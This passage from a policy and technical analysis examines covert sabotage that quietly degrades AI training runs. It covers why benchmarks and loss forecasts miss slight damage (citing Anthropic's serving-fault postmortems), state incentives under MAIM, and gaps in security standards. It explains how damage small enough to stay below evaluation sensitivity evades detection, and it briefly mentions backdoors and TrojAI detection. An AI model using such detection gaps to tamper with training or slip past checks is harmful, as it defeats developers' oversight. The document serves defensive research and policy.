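The formula also implies that a 5% setback raises the loss by only 0.0014, compared with 0.005 in the earlier discussion of the loss curve. A forecast would therefore need to be more than three times as accurate to reveal the setback.

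These conversions are approximate. The runs behind the formula used models of up to just over 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, so the 70-billion-parameter example lies well outside their range. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 runs from the colours of points on a published chart. This gave them each loss only to within about 0.01. The 2085 in their formula has a standard error of 1,293.

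*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the formula's recommended split of computing power between a larger model and more text, but this is a less demanding test than predicting the loss to the third decimal place. On one set of training runs in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large as a newer formula's when both were extended to larger models. Current models also use better data and different designs, so a developer would need to fit a formula to its own runs.

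### The faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a real case in which models got worse and evaluations did not reveal it. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software sent some requests to the wrong servers | From 5 August until 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
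| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for one older model | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token |

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual mix of feedback. The complaints became more frequent and persistent, and by late August the company had opened an investigation. Reports jumped on 29 August, after a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but engineers did not immediately connect the two.

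Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. In its early weeks, the first fault was probably too rare for a benchmark to detect. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, a score of 70% would have fallen by only 0.56 points.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had debugging tools turned on. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

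Something similar happened in March and April 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three product changes made the tool worse over about six weeks, and at first neither evaluations nor the staff's own use reproduced the problem. One of the changes was an instruction to write shorter answers. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

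Another of the changes contained a bug that made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning. The bug got through human and automated code review and several kinds of software test, and engineers took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic says user reports made the fixes possible.

All these faults were in serving (running a finished model for users) or in the product built around the model. The weights were sound, so correcting the software or settings restored quality. Damage done during training would be in the weights, and the developer would have to repeat some of the training to remove it.

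Users could also tell that something had changed because they had used the same models before the faults began. If a model was weaker from the day of its release, nobody outside the company would have seen a better version. But damage from training should be easier to detect in one way, because it could affect every answer rather than a small share of requests.

### What could replace a reference run?

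The easiest comparison is with the model's own earlier checkpoints. A developer can test each checkpoint and investigate when scores fall or stop rising. This works best on benchmarks where scores normally rise steadily. In Madaan and colleagues' runs, HellaSwag scores rose almost without interruption, while scores on GSM8k, a mathematics test, were more erratic. Checkpoint tests could expose a serious fault that began partway through a run, but not one present from the first step.

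A developer can also train smaller models first and use them to forecast how well the large one should do. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss because an ability can appear suddenly, as it did on MMLU. As with forecasts of loss, comparing the large model's results with the forecast fails if the smaller runs used the same tampered software.

Van der Wal and colleagues tried a different forecast, using patterns in the weights of smaller models to identify the two weak runs among their largest ones. The method worked with three of the four smaller sizes, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The evidence is also limited, since the team had ten large runs to fit and both weak ones had visible loss spikes.

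Small models could also help a developer learn which tests detect damage. Kaplan checked that his measurements showed no difference between two samples from the same model, then measured models he had altered by known amounts. A developer could do the same by training one small model normally and others on 10% or 30% less text. Any benchmark on which these models scored about the same would be unreliable for detecting sabotage of a similar size.

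Rival models are the most independent comparison because other companies trained them with different staff and machines, though a tampered open-source library could affect several companies at once. Rivals also use different data and methods, and may have used far more computing power. By the Chinchilla formula, training the 70-billion-parameter model on half as much text would raise its loss by about 0.022. Sabotage that wasted half the training run would therefore leave the same gap as a rival training on twice as much text.

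A company whose models repeatedly trailed its rivals' models, despite similar spending, would have good reason to investigate. It would probably look first at its data and methods, the usual causes of falling behind.

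## Would a state choose quiet degradation over other sabotage?

A state might use quiet degradation to slow a rival slightly without the rival finding out, but with the same access it could usually gain more by stealing the model or stopping the training run. There is no public evidence of a state degrading a large AI model, so the strategic arguments rest mainly on analogies with nuclear weapons programmes. Analysts also tend to discuss sabotage of AI projects in general, and few consider attacks meant to stay hidden permanently.

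### One rung of a ladder

The best-known proposal comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that states would instead threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

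*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a ladder of responses with covert sabotage near the bottom, followed by overt cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. A state can start low and give its rival a chance to back down. MIRI would prefer to prevent advanced AI development altogether and doubts that MAIM could work.

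Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of AI integrity, but think sabotage that degrades models is unlikely for now. They argue that the US and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and that AI is not yet essential to weapons development. States have mostly sabotaged military technology, as with Stuxnet, or critical infrastructure, as with the Triton malware, which attacked industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to become a similar target as it grows more important.

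Banerjee writes separately that he would not be surprised by model sabotage during an intense US–China race. He calls it "somewhat easier to detect" than a backdoor or hidden loyalty, but suspects that developers may be moving too fast to run the necessary checks. He knows of few public cases of states sabotaging each other's technology programmes, and cites Stuxnet and Operation Merlin, in which the CIA fed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. He adds that the most successful operations stay secret, which is true but isn't evidence that there were many.

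### What secrecy offers

Banerjee and Aarne say that the risk of exposure restrains states, because a state caught attacking US companies would face diplomatic consequences and might face retaliation. Quiet degradation lowers that risk in two ways. The developer may never learn that there was an attack, and if it does, it may not learn who was responsible. Other kinds of sabotage offer only the second protection. For example, Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists secretly hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables or damage its connection to the power grid as an option.

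Quiet degradation also carries less risk of war than an open attack. Delaney notes that cyberattacks between states are already normal, while missile strikes on civilian AI projects would be far outside accepted behaviour. This is the best-supported argument for degradation, since it rests on how states already act. But Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that in 2018 the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Losing a few weeks of training would presumably fall well short of that threshold.

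Secrecy could also lead states to act on mistaken suspicions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. A state that misread a rival's ordinary work could sabotage it needlessly, and a state could mistake its own software bug for sabotage by a foreign government.

A state would also hope to waste its rival's time. A developer that discovered the sabotage only at the end of a 54-day run might have to repeat the whole run. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays a country's AI development by at least six months, which would require ruining more than three such runs in a row. Damage slight enough to escape ordinary benchmarks might waste only about 16 days of each run. Doing the same to every new model would not lengthen the delay, because each run starts afresh and the developer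 would stay about 16 days behind.

Delaney estimates a 25% chance that the MAIM dynamic as a whole will slow AI development by six months or more. He takes the US as the leader and multiplies three probabilities:

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25 .$$

They are the chances that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, that it responds with effective sabotage, and that the US then backs down. These are one analyst's judgements, and they cover every method from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so the chance that quiet degradation alone causes such a delay must be much lower.

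An attacker may gain more from causing lasting distrust than from causing delay. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or claim to have done so, and that the US might then hesitate to use its own models for sensitive military work. Stuxnet offers some support by analogy, since Iranian engineers had to wonder whether each later glitch was sabotage. Delaney is writing about backdoors, though, and degradation makes a model weaker without making it act against its owner. Finding degradation would still show that an intruder had been able to change the training, and the developer would have to ask what else the intruder had changed.

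### Why an attacker might prefer something else

Degrading a run through its software requires keeping access, often for weeks, while engineers keep changing the code. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even states have a limited supply of zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A state may not want to use one up on a low-priority target. Making a model slightly worse would not justify exposing an exploit or an agent inside the company.

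The attacker would also struggle to tell whether the sabotage had worked. Without a reference run, he can't measure the lost quality any better than the developer can, even with access to the logs. He could rehearse on a small model, but there is little evidence about how damage changes with scale. A state could therefore spend months on an operation without learning whether it had wasted half of its rival's training or almost none.

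MIRI argues that sabotage would not last. Developers track a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the end, and even if they noticed late, they could return to the last good version. MIRI cites no tests of this argument, and evidence from real faults supports it only for severe damage that began partway through a run.

MIRI also notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and concludes that cyberattacks on computing hardware would at most slow a rival down. The Stuxnet comparison does not apply to tampered training software, because every machine in a run uses the same code.

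Theft is the strongest alternative to degradation. Wildeford and Delaney judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would help it keep up even if its own industry could not. Degradation would only hold the US back. A commenter on their essay, who apparently worked on *Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that theft is arguably a form of sabotage itself, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The two methods also conflict, since a state that quietly spoiled a training run would be spoiling a model it could have stolen.

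Sabotage makes more sense for a state that could make little use of stolen weights because it has too few chips to run them widely. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

Tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments in an imagined crisis, give a little evidence about what states might choose. MIRI reports that in two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the US and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited, and the exercises could not show how much damage sabotage would do to a real training run.

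### Can a hidden attack deter anyone?

To deter a rival, a state has to convince it that going ahead would leave it worse off. MIRI says that the rival must believe the state has the ability and the will to carry out its threat. Degradation that the rival doesn't notice can't convince it of either, because its government would see only a disappointing model and would have no reason to change course.

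Replying to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that it does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can prove who would be responsible. They also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

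The reply covers sabotage by an unknown attacker, but not sabotage that nobody notices. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to show a rival that others object to its project and are willing to go further, so the rival has to know that something happened. Repeated crashes with no innocent explanation would show this better than a slow loss of quality. A state could reveal a hidden attack afterwards, but doing so would end its deniability and let the developer repair the damage and remove the attacker's access.

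Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. A rival that gave in and halted its AI programme would lose about as much as one that suffered an attack, so it might as well carry on. Quiet degradation makes the threat weaker still, because the victim keeps a working model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Hidden attacks could have the same effect if the rival suspects they are possible.

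MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups, but weak enough for countries to watch and sabotage each other. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take nearly the opposite view, proposing to deter conflict by making AI development more resilient. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND criticism of MAIM.

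### What security guidance asks of developers

Security guidance for AI companies has concentrated on theft. The main framework, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines security levels by how capable an attacker a company can withstand. Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent exists for integrity. Keeping intruders out protects against both theft and sabotage, but stopping files from leaving the company doesn't prevent an employee from changing the training code.

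Banerjee and Aarne want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards that cover theft and tampering together. They would add integrity protections at three of RAND's levels:

| Level | Attackers | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 for roughly a year | Up to $10 million |
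| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 over several years | Up to about $1 billion |

The standards would require companies to track where training data came from, fingerprint each model version, have more than one person approve sensitive changes, and watch for insider threats. Banerjee and Aarne say defences at the upper two levels still need research. An attacker who made a covert operation a national priority would therefore face unfinished defences.

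Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that checking integrity during training is much harder than checking a finished model. A company can compare a finished model's weights with a stored hash, but weights change at every training step, so there is no fixed version to check against. Saving the full state at every step would take too much storage. For a model the size of Poolside's larger one, a million steps at 2.7 terabytes each would take 2.7 exabytes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research into repeatable training runs that outsiders could audit.

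*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, government officials and other experts. Its summary of the ten most important priorities begins with a national strategy to deter "nation-state theft or sabotage of critical AI assets". Another is confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to shield weights, code and data while a program runs, and could make tampering from outside those areas harder. None of the ten is specifically about checking whether a training run produced the right weights. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could benefit the company.

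*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to detect backdoors (also known as trojans) in AI models. The programme's methods were therefore not designed to find a model that is slightly worse at everything.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a rule on training integrity. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and manipulated pre-trained components. This requirement does not mention the code or hardware used for training.

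*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that could help with this gap. It records the inputs, software environment and steps of a training job and signs the record, so that users can check whether anyone has altered the results. It also runs jobs in restricted containers to limit tampering during training. But like a digital signature on software, the record would not expose a harmful change that the company had approved.
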